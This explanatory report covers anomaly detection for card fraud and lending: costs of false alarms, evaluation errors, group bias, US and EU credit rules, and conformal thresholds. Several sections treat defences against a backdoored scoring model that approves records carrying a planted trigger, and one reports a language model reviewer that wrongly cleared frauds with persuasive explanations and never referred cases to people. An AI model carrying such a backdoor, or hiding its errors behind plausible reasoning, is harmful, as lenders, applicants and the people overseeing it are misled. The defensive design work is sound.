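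For the true weight to be 13, a wrongful decline must cost 13 times as much as a missed fraud. As a rough example, suppose a shop makes €20 profit on a €100 sale and loses €80 of goods when the sale is fraudulent. A wrongful decline then costs €20 at once, a quarter of the cost of a missed fraud. To reach 13 × €80 = €1,040, the shop must lose another €1,020 in future profit. If 32% of declined customers never return, as Javelin reports, each lost customer would have to be worth about €3,200 in future profit, or about 160 more purchases of the same size. Few shops have customers that loyal, though the weight might be closer to 13 for a card issuer that loses a customer for decades.

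### What does one false alarm cost?

A firm can work out its own figures. The main distinction is between declining a payment automatically and holding it for review. Let p be the chance that an alarm is right, L the loss from a missed fraud and C the cost of refusing a genuine customer. Declining pays if

p × L > (1 − p) × C

Holding the payment adds a review cost r to every alarm but replaces C with the smaller cost D of delaying a genuine customer. If reviewers always reach the right answer, holding pays if

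p × L > r + (1 − p) × D

If a fraud loses €100, a review costs €5 and a delay costs €2 (figures invented for illustration), review is worthwhile once about 7% of alarms are right. Every detector in the card test exceeds that rate, even isolation forest at 9%. Precision is only 0.05% for the trigger used once in a million payments, so review is worthwhile only if each use of the trigger would cost the firm more than about €13,700. Few card payments are that large, but many loans are. Finding one trigger might also expose the backdoor and prevent later losses, which would justify a higher cost per alarm.

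If each alert takes ten minutes to review, the 765 alarms that the autoencoder would raise on the full card dataset would take about 128 hours. The dataset covers two days of payments, so this would occupy eight full-time reviewers, who would spend slightly more than half their time on genuine customers. For the rare trigger, reviewers would spend about 326 hours on false alarms for each trigger found. Merchants in the Merchant Risk Council survey estimated that they already screened about a quarter of orders by hand, and a lack of internal resources was their biggest problem in managing fraud.

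**Declined purchases.** Fraud checks are hardest to get right when the cardholder is not present, because it is harder to authenticate the card and its owner remotely (Kansas City Fed, 2017). Merchants in the survey said they rejected about 6% of online orders on suspicion of fraud. Just over half put their false-positive rate between 2% and 10%, and 19% put it above 10%. The low end of that range, 2%, is 14 times the autoencoder's false-positive rate in the card test.

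These figures are partly guesses, since a merchant that rejects an order rarely learns whether it was genuine. Some respondents may also have reported false positives as a share of rejected orders instead of all orders. *E-commerce payments enter the age of managed complexity*, from the trade publication Payments Industry Intelligence, reports that the 2026 edition of the survey found that fraud had risen from 3.0% to 3.5% of orders and that false positives might be increasing too.

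**Lost customers.** Few independent figures exist, and the best-known figures are old. In Javelin's *Overcoming False Positives*, 26% of cardholders who had been wrongly declined bought less from the merchant afterwards and 32% stopped shopping there. Javelin also reported that 39% abandoned the card. Riskified, which sells fraud software, sponsored the paper. Only about 15% of the 3,200 survey respondents had been wrongly declined, so the percentages probably come from fewer than 500 people describing their own behaviour.

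The estimates also vary a good deal. Javelin estimated the share of cardholders with a wrongful decline at 15% in 2014. *Addressing the Threat of False Positive Declines* (Marchini, 2018), a later report from the same company, estimated that 6.7% of consumers were affected in 2017. A firm would learn more by comparing its own declined customers' later spending with that of similar customers whose payments went through.

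False alarms can erode reviewers' trust in the detector. A reviewer who handles 50 alerts a day from the rare-trigger detector would see a real trigger about once every 39 working days, and could clear every alert unread and be right more than 99.9% of the time. The recall of the whole process is the detector's recall multiplied by the reviewers', so if reviewers wrongly clear half of the real cases, overall recall falls from 73% to 37%. A trigger made of ordinary values is especially easy to clear by mistake because nothing on the form looks wrong.

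### Could software review the alerts?

An automated reviewer would allow a larger alert budget, but only if its decisions were good. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, Sharma (2026) gave a language model 60 uncertain cases from a fraud classifier, half of them fraudulent. For each case the model could look up the transaction, the classifier's score and the reasons for it, the accounts involved and similar past cases.

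The language model was right in 65.0% of cases, compared with 71.7% for treating every classifier score of 0.5 or more as fraud. The two methods gave different results in eight cases. In each, the model cleared a payment that the classifier had flagged as fraud, which corrected two errors and introduced six.

In one of the six, the classifier gave a large cash withdrawal a 68% chance of being fraudulent, partly because of its high reconstruction error. The language model cleared it because the most similar genuine case was closer than the most similar fraud, and its written explanation was coherent but wrong.

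The sample was small, and the model, Llama 3.3 70B, dates from 2024 and is far weaker than current ones, so the result is weak evidence of what a good automated reviewer could do now. A firm should still make this comparison before it hands over its alerts, because a reviewer that clears too many will dismiss fraud the detector caught, and a persuasive explanation makes this harder to notice.

### Why published results look better than this

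Many papers report precision and recall above 95% on the same card data. Hayat and Magnier (2025), in *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance*, examined 20 such approaches and found or suspected basic evaluation errors in many of them.

The most common error involves oversampling, which adds artificial frauds so that a classifier has more to learn from. The usual method, SMOTE, creates each one by blending a real fraud x with a similar fraud x′:

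new fraud = x + δ(x′ − x)

where δ is a random number between 0 and 1. This is legitimate within the training data. But if researchers oversample first and split the data afterwards, the test set fills up with blends of frauds that the classifier has already seen. Balancing the card dataset in this way takes 283,823 artificial frauds, so 99.8% of the "frauds" in the test would be artificial. To show how much this matters, Hayat and Magnier made the mistake on purpose with a simple neural network, which then reached a recall of 99.9%.

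Balancing the test set would inflate precision even without leakage. If half the payments were fraudulent, the autoencoder from the card test would have a precision of 99.8%. Isolation forest would have 98%, compared with 9% at the real fraud rate. Readers should therefore check the share of fraud in the test set before relying on the precision.

Accuracy is even less informative, because a program that never flags anything is right about 99.8% of the time on the card data. Hayat and Magnier point out that one published network did worse, with an accuracy of about 97%.

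Random splits cause a less obvious problem. Fraudsters often use the same card or method several times in quick succession, so a random split can put some of these payments in the training data and the rest in the test data. In live use, a firm can learn only from past payments. Hayat and Magnier found that most studies ignored the order of events. Bourla's 28% recall comes from a test that kept events in order, but the data and threshold differ too much from those of other studies to tell how much of the gap in recall this explains.

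Simulated data can contain clues that no real fraudster would leave. Sharma used PaySim, an artificial set of 6.4 million mobile payments, and at first obtained an average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall, of 0.998 out of 1. The score was this high because a quirk of the simulator made the change in the sender's balance match the amount sent in 99.45% of frauds but only 21.3% of genuine payments. Without the sender's balances, average precision fell to 0.768.

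The card dataset's publishers replaced nearly all the original features with principal components, which are uncorrelated with each other, to protect privacy. This conversion can turn an unusual combination of features into an unusual value of a single component. In the income and credit limit example, one component would be the difference between the two features. The record (2, −2) is nearly nine standard deviations from the average on that component, so a simple range check would catch it. Good results on this dataset therefore don't show that a detector would find the same combinations in the original features.

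### Thresholds that flag 1% of everything

Fariha, Khan and colleagues (2025) analysed a year of card transactions with an autoencoder, isolation forest and one-class SVM. In *Advanced fraud detection using machine learning models*, they report that their system detects about 1–2% of transactions as anomalies. But they set the autoencoder to flag the 1% of transactions with the largest errors and gave the other two detectors matching settings, so the detectors would have flagged about 1% of transactions even in a dataset with no fraud.

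A percentile threshold is a sensible way to keep to an alert budget, and Bourla uses one too. But the number of flags is then a choice, so it doesn't show how many of them are correct. If 0.172% of payments are fraudulent and the detector flags 1%, precision cannot exceed about 17% even if it finds every fraud.

The paper's target, a detection rate of at least 95% with a false positive rate below 5%, is less strict than it sounds. At a fraud rate of 0.172%, a detector that barely met it would have a precision of about 3%.

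### Does reconstruction error help a fraud classifier?

A firm with labels for past fraud can train an ordinary classifier and give it the autoencoder's reconstruction error as one more feature. The classifier then learns from the labels when a high error indicates fraud, and the autoencoder does not need a separate alert budget.

Sharma tested this on PaySim after removing the simulator's clue. The autoencoder was trained only on genuine payments and compressed ten features into four numbers. XGBoost was given the ten features with or without the reconstruction error. A third version added features describing the network of accounts, such as how many different senders had paid the recipient. The table gives the average precision on all test payments and on the 103,165 difficult ones, which the basic classifier had scored between 0.2 and 0.8.

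| Features | All test payments | Difficult payments |
|---|---:|---:|
| Basic features | 0.7677 | 0.0062 |
| With reconstruction error | 0.7662 | 0.0138 |
| With account network | 0.7611 | 0.0086 |
| With both | 0.7617 | 0.0087 |

The reconstruction error did not help overall. This is not surprising, because the autoencoder calculates it from the same ten features that XGBoost already has. The error only summarises how unusual the values are together, and with thousands of labelled frauds XGBoost can learn the useful part of that by itself.

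Average precision on the difficult payments more than doubled, to 0.0138. Random guessing would score about 0.002, so the error contained some information about fraud, but the score is still far too low for reviewers to work through these payments efficiently. The comparison also favours the new features because Sharma selected payments that the basic classifier was unsure about, so almost any different model had a chance to look better. The experiment used a single random split, and the difficult group contained only 184 frauds.

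Sharma did not report how the autoencoder performed alone, and Poovendran and colleagues did not test a supervised classifier, so neither study compares the two uses directly. Bourla found that one group of purchases picked out by the autoencoder contained a lot of fraud, but the purchases closest to that group were among the least fraudulent in the data. A rule that flagged everything near the group would have raised many false alarms, so Bourla passed each purchase's distance from the group to the classifier instead.

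A firm with good labels should therefore expect little help with ordinary fraud from adding reconstruction error to its classifier. For a planted trigger, adding it could even be a mistake. The classifier learns from past cases how much weight to give the error, and if most unusual payments in the past were genuine, it will learn to discount the signal that might reveal a new trigger. If the classifier is itself the scoring model with the backdoor, the trigger can override the error along with every other feature. A detector meant to guard against tampering therefore needs its own threshold and its own share of the reviewers' time, so that it can stop a record whatever the scoring model's output.

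## What do false alarms cost in credit decisions?

A lender makes far fewer decisions than a card network, and each one involves more money, so the lender can spend longer on each flagged record. But it learns much less about whether its flags were right. Cardholders usually report a fraudulent payment within weeks, while a borrower may repay for a year before defaulting. If the lender refuses an applicant, it can't see whether they would have repaid, so it may never learn that a flag was wrong.

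### Outcomes the lender never sees

A lender that automatically refuses every flagged application cannot tell from its records how many of those applicants would have repaid. If the detector is meant to find false statements or data errors, the lender can use documents to check whether a flag was correct within days, but only if someone asks for them.

Lenders can try to estimate the missing outcomes from approved applicants with similar records. That works badly for flagged applicants, because the detector flags a record when the data contain few others like it. Credit bureau records may later show whether a refused applicant repaid a loan from another lender, but people who found another lender may be more likely to repay than those who did not.

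Refusals can also distort the next version of the detector. Suppose 2% of applicants are recent migrants, the detector leads the lender to refuse half of them, and the lender otherwise approves everyone at the same rate. Migrants then make up about 1% of approved loans. If the lender uses those loans as its new reference data, migrants will seem about half as common as they are, and the detector may flag even more of them. The lender can avoid this problem by using all genuine applications as reference data, including those it refused.

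### What would 1,000 flags cost?

Consider a lender that receives 100,000 applications and flags 1% of them. The calculation below uses these invented assumptions:

- Of the 1,000 flagged applications, 100 contain a real problem, such as a false statement, and 900 are genuine.
- The scoring model would approve 60% of the genuine applicants, or 540 people. Of these, 5% (27) would default and 513 would repay.
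- The average loan is €10,000. The lender earns €600 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses €6,000 on a default.
- A review takes 45 minutes, costs €60 an hour and delays the applicant by three days.
- Reviewers catch all 100 problems and approve the same 540 genuine applicants as the scoring model would.
- Because of the delay, 10% of those 540 people borrow elsewhere, and they are as likely to default as the rest.

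| | Refuse all flagged applications | Review all flagged applications |
|---|---:|---:|
| Review hours | 0 | 750 |
| Cost of reviews | €0 | €45,000 |
| Good borrowers delayed | 0 | 513 |
| Good borrowers lost | 513 | 51 |
| Lending lost | €5,400,000 | €540,000 |
| Profit lost on good borrowers | €307,800 | €30,780 |
| Default losses avoided | €162,000 | €16,200 |
| Net cost | €145,800 | €59,580 |

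Both policies stop the same 100 problem applications. Review pays for itself if these would have cost the lender more than about €600 each on average, and automatic refusal does so above about €1,460 each. If only one of the 1,000 flags were a real problem, as might happen with a rare trigger, stopping it would have to save about €61,000 to justify the reviews.

The result depends heavily on how many flagged applicants would default. Lending to a group is profitable on these figures as long as

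(1 − d) × €600 > d × €6,000

where d is the group's default rate. The two sides are equal at a default rate of 9.1%. If the 540 genuine applicants defaulted more often than that, refusing them would save money, but a lender that refuses them all cannot find out.

The lender could estimate the default rate among flagged applicants whom the scoring model would approve by lending to a random sample of them. If 5 of 100 defaulted, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 2% to 11%, which includes the break-even rate. If 15 of 300 defaulted, it would run from about 3% to 8%, and the lender would know that automatic refusals were losing money. The lender would earn an average of €270 per sampled loan at a 5% default rate, but at 15% it would lose €390 per loan, or €117,000 on 300 loans.

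None of these figures includes the harm to the people refused, who may have to pay more elsewhere or go without a loan.

### Who gets flagged?

False alarms harm some groups much more than others. People with short credit histories, recent migrants and members of small groups may be rare in the reference data.

Take the linear autoencoder for income and credit limit. Suppose that 2% of applicants have recently arrived in the country. Their incomes vary as much as everyone else's, but their total credit limit is always −2, because other lenders don't yet know them. If they are too few to change what the network learns, their reconstruction error is

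(x₁ + 2)² / 4

where x₁ is their income. A threshold of 0.33 flags 1% of other applicants but about 80% of recent arrivals. The lender might raise the threshold to 1 to bring the overall flag rate back to 1%. The detector would then flag half of the recent arrivals and fewer than one in 100,000 other people. Out of 100,000 applications, practically all of the 1,000 flags would fall on the 2,000 recent arrivals, although the detector has no information about nationality or immigration status.

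The gaps are smaller in real data. Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (*FairOD*, 2020) trained a plain autoencoder without using each person's group as an input. They sampled the data so that one group was about four times as large as the other and 5% of each group were true anomalies, such as people behind on their card payments. A fair detector should have flagged both groups at about the same rate. The table also shows the results for FairOD, their corrected autoencoder.

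| Dataset | Larger group / smaller group | Plain autoencoder | FairOD |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Card defaults | Over 25 / 25 and under | 4.5% / 6.4% | 4.7% / 6.6% |
| Personal incomes | Men / women | 3.6% / 4.3% | 5.0% / 5.1% |
| Tweets | Mainstream / African-American English | 3.7% / 10.2% | 4.9% / 5.3% |
| Artificial data | Simulated groups | 2.6% / 12.8% | 5.0% / 5.0% |

On the card data, the plain autoencoder flagged younger customers 44% more often than older ones, although both groups were equally likely to be behind on payments. The largest gap was in the artificial data, where one of the two features differed between the groups but carried no information about who was a true anomaly.

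### Why do detectors flag one group more than another?

Group size is only one possible cause. Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024), in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, simulated two groups of 1,000 people with the same share of true anomalies, either 5% or 10%. Each person had five features that revealed the group, five that were relevant to the anomalies and five that were irrelevant to both. The researchers then changed one group at a time in a known way and tested four detectors.

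With up to 80% of one group removed, the autoencoder flagged the remaining members too often. A small group contributes little to the total training loss, so the network does not learn to rebuild that group's records well. Isolation forest over-flagged the smaller group even more, because the group's records were now in a sparse region and easier to separate. LOF wrongly flagged more of the larger group, because it compares each record with its own neighbours. FairOD kept the flag rates equal between the groups.

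Two other changes also caused problems for FairOD. When the researchers made one group's features more variable, all four detectors wrongly flagged more of its members if the true anomalies were scattered. There was little difference between the groups if the anomalies formed a tight cluster. A lender might see scattered anomalies among people whose incomes vary widely.

The researchers also split one group into many small subgroups, some of which partly resembled the other group. The autoencoder and LOF then flagged the split group much more often. FairOD balanced the overall flag rates better but still produced more false positives in the split group. Recent migrants could be such a group, since they include students, surgeons and refugees with very different finances.

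These simulations were simple, so they show what causes the gaps but not how large the gaps would be at a real lender. Ding and colleagues also used the true labels to choose each detector's best settings. A lender without labels could not do that, so its results might be worse.

### What do the corrections cost?

FairOD adds two terms to the autoencoder's usual loss:

loss = α × reconstruction error + (1 − α) × |correlation between score and group| + γ × ranking loss

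The correlation term brings the average scores of the two groups closer. On its own, it would allow the network to equalise flag rates by flagging random members of one group. The ranking loss discourages this by keeping the people with the highest original scores near the top of their own group. The settings α and γ control the balance. FairOD requires each person's group label during training but not when it scores a new application.

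On the card data, the dataset most like a lender's, the correction only reduced the gap from 1.95 percentage points to 1.92, although the FairOD study reports a large average improvement over its six datasets. This is possibly because, with two groups, zero correlation means only that their average scores are equal. For example, if both groups have normally distributed scores with the same average but standard deviations of 1 and 1.3, a threshold that flags 1% of the first group flags 3.7% of the second. Shekhar and colleagues acknowledge that removing the correlation does not guarantee that scores are independent of the group.

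FairOD did not make detection much worse. On the card data, average precision rose slightly for both groups, from 0.194 to 0.213 for older customers and from 0.158 to 0.173 for younger ones. *Fair Outlier Detection* (P and Abraham, 2020) similarly reports that its corrected version of LOF was much fairer, sometimes with a slight loss of quality.

A lender could guarantee equal flag rates by setting a separate threshold for each group, but it would have to know each applicant's group at scoring time and treat the groups differently. Shekhar and colleagues reject this approach, noting that such treatment is unlawful in several important settings. Ding and colleagues think it may be the only remedy when the groups really differ. Separate thresholds would still not help a small subgroup within a larger group.

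Equal flag rates are not always the right goal. If one group's files contain twice as many errors, equal rates will miss more errors in that group or raise more false alarms in the other. The lender cannot learn the true error rates from reviewed flags alone. Shekhar and colleagues prove that if a detector is better than random and flags all groups at the same rate, true anomalies will be more common among the flagged members of at least one group than in that group as a whole. A classifier that learns from reviewed flags as if they were a fair sample can therefore inherit the detector's bias.

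A less contentious option is to train a separate detector for applicants with short credit histories, because the length of a credit history is an ordinary credit feature. This detector would learn that low limits are normal for these applicants at any income. However, it would need enough reference records, and the lender would still have to check its flag rates by group.

### Is "your application was unusual" a lawful reason for refusal?

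Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires US lenders to explain refusals. Its section on notices, the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If the lender refuses a consumer, it must give specific reasons or a notice of the right to request them. It cannot simply cite its internal standards or say that the applicant's credit score was too low to qualify.

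"Your application was unusual" would almost certainly be too vague a reason for refusing credit, because it reports the result of an internal check without naming anything in the application. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender actually considered or scored. If a lender uses both a credit score and human judgement, the reasons must come from whichever part the applicant failed. By the same logic, a lender that refuses an applicant because of an anomaly flag could not cite a short employment history as the reason if it only lowered the credit score.

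"Credit limits in relation to income" would be more specific. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, and "length of residence" is an acceptable reason under the commentary. But the reason must be true, and an autoencoder's per-feature errors can point to the wrong feature, as they did for the clerk's mistyped credit limit. An attacker may also learn from a specific reason which values to change next time.

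In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew two circulars about these notices, including one on decisions that use complex algorithms, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The duty to give specific reasons remains in force because it comes from the regulation itself.

Holding an application for review is different from refusing it, and the lender does not owe the applicant reasons for a short delay. But the 30-day period begins once the lender has all the information it normally considers, and a backlog of reviews does not extend it. If the 1,000 flags in the cost example arrived in one month, a reviewer who cleared ten a day would need 100 working days, so the lender would need about five reviewers to finish within a month.

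If reviewers need a document from the applicant, the lender can send a notice of incompleteness within the 30 days. The notice must name the missing information, set a reasonable deadline and warn that the lender will not consider the application further without a reply. A lender that already has enough information to decide cannot give incompleteness as its reason for refusing.

When a credit score falls in a grey area and a reviewer then refuses the application, the commentary requires the lender to give reasons from both the score and the review. A lender would be wise to do the same when a reviewer refuses an application after an anomaly flag, giving reasons from both the flag and the review. "We could not verify your income" is more informative to the applicant than the flag, but it may not be the whole reason.

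### US rules on unequal treatment and model risk

Until this year, Regulation B included an "effects test", under which a neutral practice could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the agency removed the test in a rule issued on 22 April 2026, which also states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise this kind of liability. The legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the change took effect on 21 July. Opponents have challenged the rule in court but did not ask for a preliminary injunction, and the parties will file arguments into January 2027.

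Under the current federal rule, a detector that unintentionally flags more migrants does not violate Regulation B for that reason alone. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* warns that the rule does not broadly eliminate liability for disproportionate harm, and that lenders still may not treat protected groups differently or intentionally use neutral criteria as a proxy for a protected trait. Separate thresholds for different ethnic groups would therefore be risky even if the lender meant to help. Outside mortgage lending, US lenders generally may not ask applicants about their race, so many lack the data to train FairOD or even to measure the gap.

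US banking regulators replaced their main guidance on model risk in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model broadly enough to include an autoencoder, though not a simple range check. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

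The guidance recommends comparing a model's output with real outcomes, but a lender cannot do this for the applicants it refuses. It also warns that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds risk. That applies to a detector that a bank tested for finding data errors and later used to refuse applicants.

In its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC, which regulates national banks, withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. It also announced plans to ask for information about how banks use AI, so more changes may follow.

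### EU rules on automated credit decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender can still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract or the applicant has explicitly consented, but the applicant can then demand human intervention and contest the result. National or EU law can also authorise automated decisions, with safeguards.

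In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision when lenders draw strongly on it. The same reasoning could cover a vendor's anomaly score that nearly always leads to refusal. Adding a human reviewer would be a weak defence if the reviewer followed the software's recommendation without looking at the case.

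The EU's AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight and controls on training data. Leaseurope, a leasing industry association, says these systems include AI that judges individuals' creditworthiness. The duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. Cooley reports that this law entered into force on 27 July. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for credit scoring.

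The AI Act makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud, so a detector used only to detect fraud may avoid the high-risk duties. A detector that helps decide who is creditworthy probably will not, and a lender that uses the same anomaly score for both purposes would have difficulty relying on the exception.

The amending law also extends the legal basis for processing some personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This could help EU lenders check whether a detector flags some ethnic groups more often than others.

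### When a flag helps the applicant

The newly arrived surgeon may be better off with a flag than without one. Suppose that only eight people in the scoring model's training data had a high income and no local credit history, and that two of them defaulted. The observed default rate is 25%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 3% to 65%. A refusal based on those eight people would rest on very little evidence. If the application is flagged, a reviewer can look at an employment contract and a foreign credit report instead.

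Review can also correct mistakes in an applicant's file, such as the bankruptcies that Equifax failed to delete. These would count against the applicant in a scoring model, but a flag might prompt the lender to check them before refusing credit.

A flag can improve an applicant's chances only if reviewers can overrule the scoring model's refusals. In the cost example, the model would refuse 360 of the 900 genuine applicants. If reviewers approved 36 of them and 5% of those defaulted, the lender would earn about €9,700 after losses. That would offset two-thirds of the €14,580 it loses, net of avoided defaults, when delayed applicants go elsewhere.

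An unusual record can still get a reliable score. For example, an applicant with a rare occupation but ordinary finances may be easy to score. A lender can test whether flagged records get less reliable scores by comparing predicted and actual default rates for flagged and unflagged borrowers on loans it has already approved. If the predictions are equally accurate for both groups, the lender cannot justify delaying flagged applications by saying that the delay protects applicants from bad scores.

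## How should a detector be run and tested in production?

Suppose a lender receives an online application that gives an income of €95,000 and total credit limits of €500. Validation rules first check for impossible entries, such as a job that began before the applicant was born or a loan term the lender doesn't offer, and return them to the applicant for correction. This application passes because both values are possible.

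The software then saves a copy of the values the scoring model will receive and gives that copy to the detector. If the two filled in missing values differently, the detector might clear a version of the record that the scoring model never received. The scoring model and the detector can run at the same time, which helps with card payments, where decisions must be almost immediate.

When the scoring model approves an application that the detector flags, the flag has to take priority, because a tampered model would approve any record that carries its trigger. The application goes to a review queue, along with the features that had the largest reconstruction errors. Reviewers should form a view before they see the model's score, since that score could come from a tampered model. The system logs the record, both scores, the software versions and the final decision so that staff can retrace the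 case later.

The lender also has to decide in advance what happens if the detector crashes. If records go through unchecked while it is down, an attacker has a reason to overload it. A lender can hold loan applications for a few hours, but a payment firm can't hold payments that long, so it might rely on range checks and lower its payment limits until the detector is back.

### What should happen to a flagged record?

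The possible responses differ mainly in how much harm they do when the flag is wrong.

| Response | If the flag is wrong | If the record carries a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Log it and carry on | No harm to the applicant | The attacker succeeds, but the log may help a later investigation |
| Send it for review | A delay and some staff time | The reviewer may stop it |
| Use a simpler model | A less accurate decision | The trigger fails, unless the simpler model has the same backdoor |
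| Refuse it | A good applicant loses the loan | The trigger fails, but the attacker learns that something caught it |

A new detector should only log its flags for the first few weeks. The lender can then see how many applicants it flags, and what kinds, before it delays anyone. Automatic refusal is hard to justify at any stage, because the score doesn't distinguish an attacker from a legitimate applicant with an unusual profile, such as a newly arrived surgeon.

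The simpler model could be a scorecard built by the lender's own staff, with about ten features. It is most useful for comparison with the main model. If both models approve a flagged applicant, a trigger probably made no difference to the result, and the lender can proceed without delay. If only the main model approves, the application goes to a reviewer. If the models agreed on 85% of 1,000 flagged applications, reviewers would have 150 to read. The comparison is worthless if both models were trained on the same poisoned records, and it won't catch a data error that skews both results.

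Sharma tried a similar rule on the 60 transactions that a language model had reviewed. A case went to a person if the language model disagreed with the classifier and the classifier's score was at most 0.35 or at least 0.65. The rule selected two cases, and the language model was wrong in both. But the rule missed the language model's other 19 errors, and Sharma designed it after looking at the same 60 cases. The language model had the option to refer cases for human review but never used it, which is a reason to use a fixed rule to select them.

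### Who controls the reference data?

The detector protects against a dishonest supplier only if the supplier can't alter its training data. The lender should copy applications as customers submitted them, before they pass through any of the supplier's software, including applications the lender refused. Records from before the supplier's involvement are the safest. The lender should keep the copy on a system where the supplier has no account.

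The lender can also compute a cryptographic hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits a single value. The hash and the file should be kept by different staff, since an insider who controls both could replace both. A matching hash shows that the file hasn't changed since the lender computed the hash, but the file may already have contained poisoned records by then. The code that converts and scales the features needs the same protection, because a change there can lower a record's reconstruction error without altering the record.

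*Guideline E-23*, which Canada's financial regulator, OSFI, will apply from 1 May 2027, says that a model's data should be representative and traceable, with a documented origin. It also lists outlier detection among the data quality checks that institutions should run regularly.

Hardware partly determines how much history the training data can include. Sattarov and colleagues could process only several months of German loan data at once. A lender with the same problem could sample from a whole year instead of using the latest quarter. Otherwise, a detector trained on spring data might flag ordinary Christmas borrowing as anomalous.

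The lender has to keep some normal records out of training and use them to set the threshold. These records need the same safekeeping as the ones used for training.

### Setting the threshold with conformal p-values

AnoMATE, the Bundesbank's detector, produces a score and leaves the threshold to the user. Conformal p-values are a way to choose a threshold with a known false positive rate. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe the method and provide software for it. The detector scores n held-out normal records, and each new record then gets

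p = (1 + number of held-out records that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

To aim for a false positive rate of 0.1%, the lender flags every record with a p-value of 0.1% or less.

In the linear autoencoder example with income and credit limit, the detector compares each new record's error with the errors of 9,999 held-out records. The record (2, −2) has an error of 4. No held-out record has an error near that, so p is 1/10,000, or 0.01%, and the detector flags the record. The record (1, −0.4) has an error of 0.49. If the features follow a normal distribution, about 17 held-out records have a larger error, so p is about 18/10,000, or 0.18%, and the detector does not flag the record.

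The formula works because a new record that is normal and comes from the same population as the held-out ones is equally likely to take any of the 10,000 places when all the scores are ranked. Its chance of landing in the top ten is therefore 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. Statisticians call the underlying assumption exchangeability, meaning that the order in which the records arrived gives no information about their scores. The scores don't have to follow a normal distribution, and the result holds for a bad detector as well as a good one, although a bad one will catch few anomalies.

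The scoring rule must be fixed before the held-out records are scored. The standard software for ECOD and COPOD breaks this condition because a record's score depends on the other records in its batch. A lender can apply the method to a detector it already runs, as long as it has normal records that were not used in training.

**What 0.1% guarantees.** A normal record has at most a 0.1% chance of setting off the detector, averaged over all the held-out sets that the lender might have drawn. The lender has only one such set, and it may be an unlucky one. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, give the distribution of the actual rate, which is

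Beta(k, n + 1 − k)

where k is 0.001 × (n + 1), rounded down. This table shows what that means for three sizes of held-out set.

| Held-out records | Flagged if the new record ranks in the top | 95% range for the actual false positive rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 999 | 1 | 0.003% to 0.37% |
| 9,999 | 10 | 0.05% to 0.17% |
| 99,999 | 100 | 0.08% to 0.12% |

With fewer than 999 held-out records, the detector could never flag anything, because the smallest possible p-value would be above the 0.1% threshold. Bates and colleagues also offer a stricter p-value that is valid for at least a chosen share of held-out sets, such as 90%, but it lowers recall somewhat. With 1,000 held-out records, one version of this correction raises the smallest possible p-value to about 0.46%, so the lender would need about 4,600 records before the detector could flag anything at the 0.1% threshold.

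The guarantee does not cover recall. The record (6, 6) has a reconstruction error of 0, so every held-out record scores at least as high and the record's own p-value is 1, the least anomalous value possible. The guarantee also does not hold for each group separately, so nearly all the false alarms could fall on recent arrivals.

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% can still produce many alarms. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) sets its threshold at this rate to detect attacks in a stream of measurements taken every 10 seconds, and reports an expected false alarm about every three hours. At the same rate, a firm that processes a million payments a day would get about 1,000 false alarms a day.

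### Controlling the share of false alarms

A firm may care more about the share of its alarms that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls that share, on average, for a batch of m records. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

k-th smallest p-value ≤ k × α / m

where α is the share of false alarms the firm will accept. It then flags the k records with the smallest p-values. Hennhöfer and colleagues ran it on a public dataset of space shuttle readings with α at 20%. In that run, 18% of the alarms were false and recall was 99%.

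The procedure works better for common problems than for a rare trigger. Suppose a batch has 10,000 applications, the lender accepts 10% false alarms, and it has 9,999 held-out records. The smallest possible p-value is 1/10,000, and the procedure flags applications at that value only if it flags at least 10 in total. Nine applications with the same trigger could outscore every held-out record and still not be flagged if nothing else in the batch looked odd. To flag a single application on its own, the lender would need 99,999 held-out records.

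### One strange record or a changing population?

A conformal threshold no longer holds the flag rate at its target when new records stop resembling the held-out ones. In the linear example, if card companies raise everyone's credit limit by half a standard deviation while incomes stay the same, the flag rate rises from 0.1% to about 1.5%. A lender with 100,000 applications a month would get roughly 1,500 flags instead of 100, even though no applicant has made a mistake or lied.

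Counting flags is a slow way to notice this. Among 200 applications, the lender would expect 0.2 flags before the change and 3 after it. The p-values of the unflagged records are much more informative. Without a change, 5% of normal records have a p-value of 5% or less, which is 10 out of 200. After the change, the share is about 20%, or 40 out of 200, which is far too many to be chance.

Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a test that runs continuously, called a conformal martingale. It works like a gambler who bets that small p-values will turn up, at odds that are fair if nothing has changed. The gambler starts with 1, and after n records has

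M = ε p₁^(ε−1) × ε p₂^(ε−1) × … × ε pₙ^(ε−1)

where ε is a number between 0 and 1. With ε at 0.5, each record multiplies the total by 0.5/√p. A p-value of 4% multiplies it by 2.5, and one of 64% by 0.625. If the bets are fair, the chance that the total ever reaches 100 is at most 1%.

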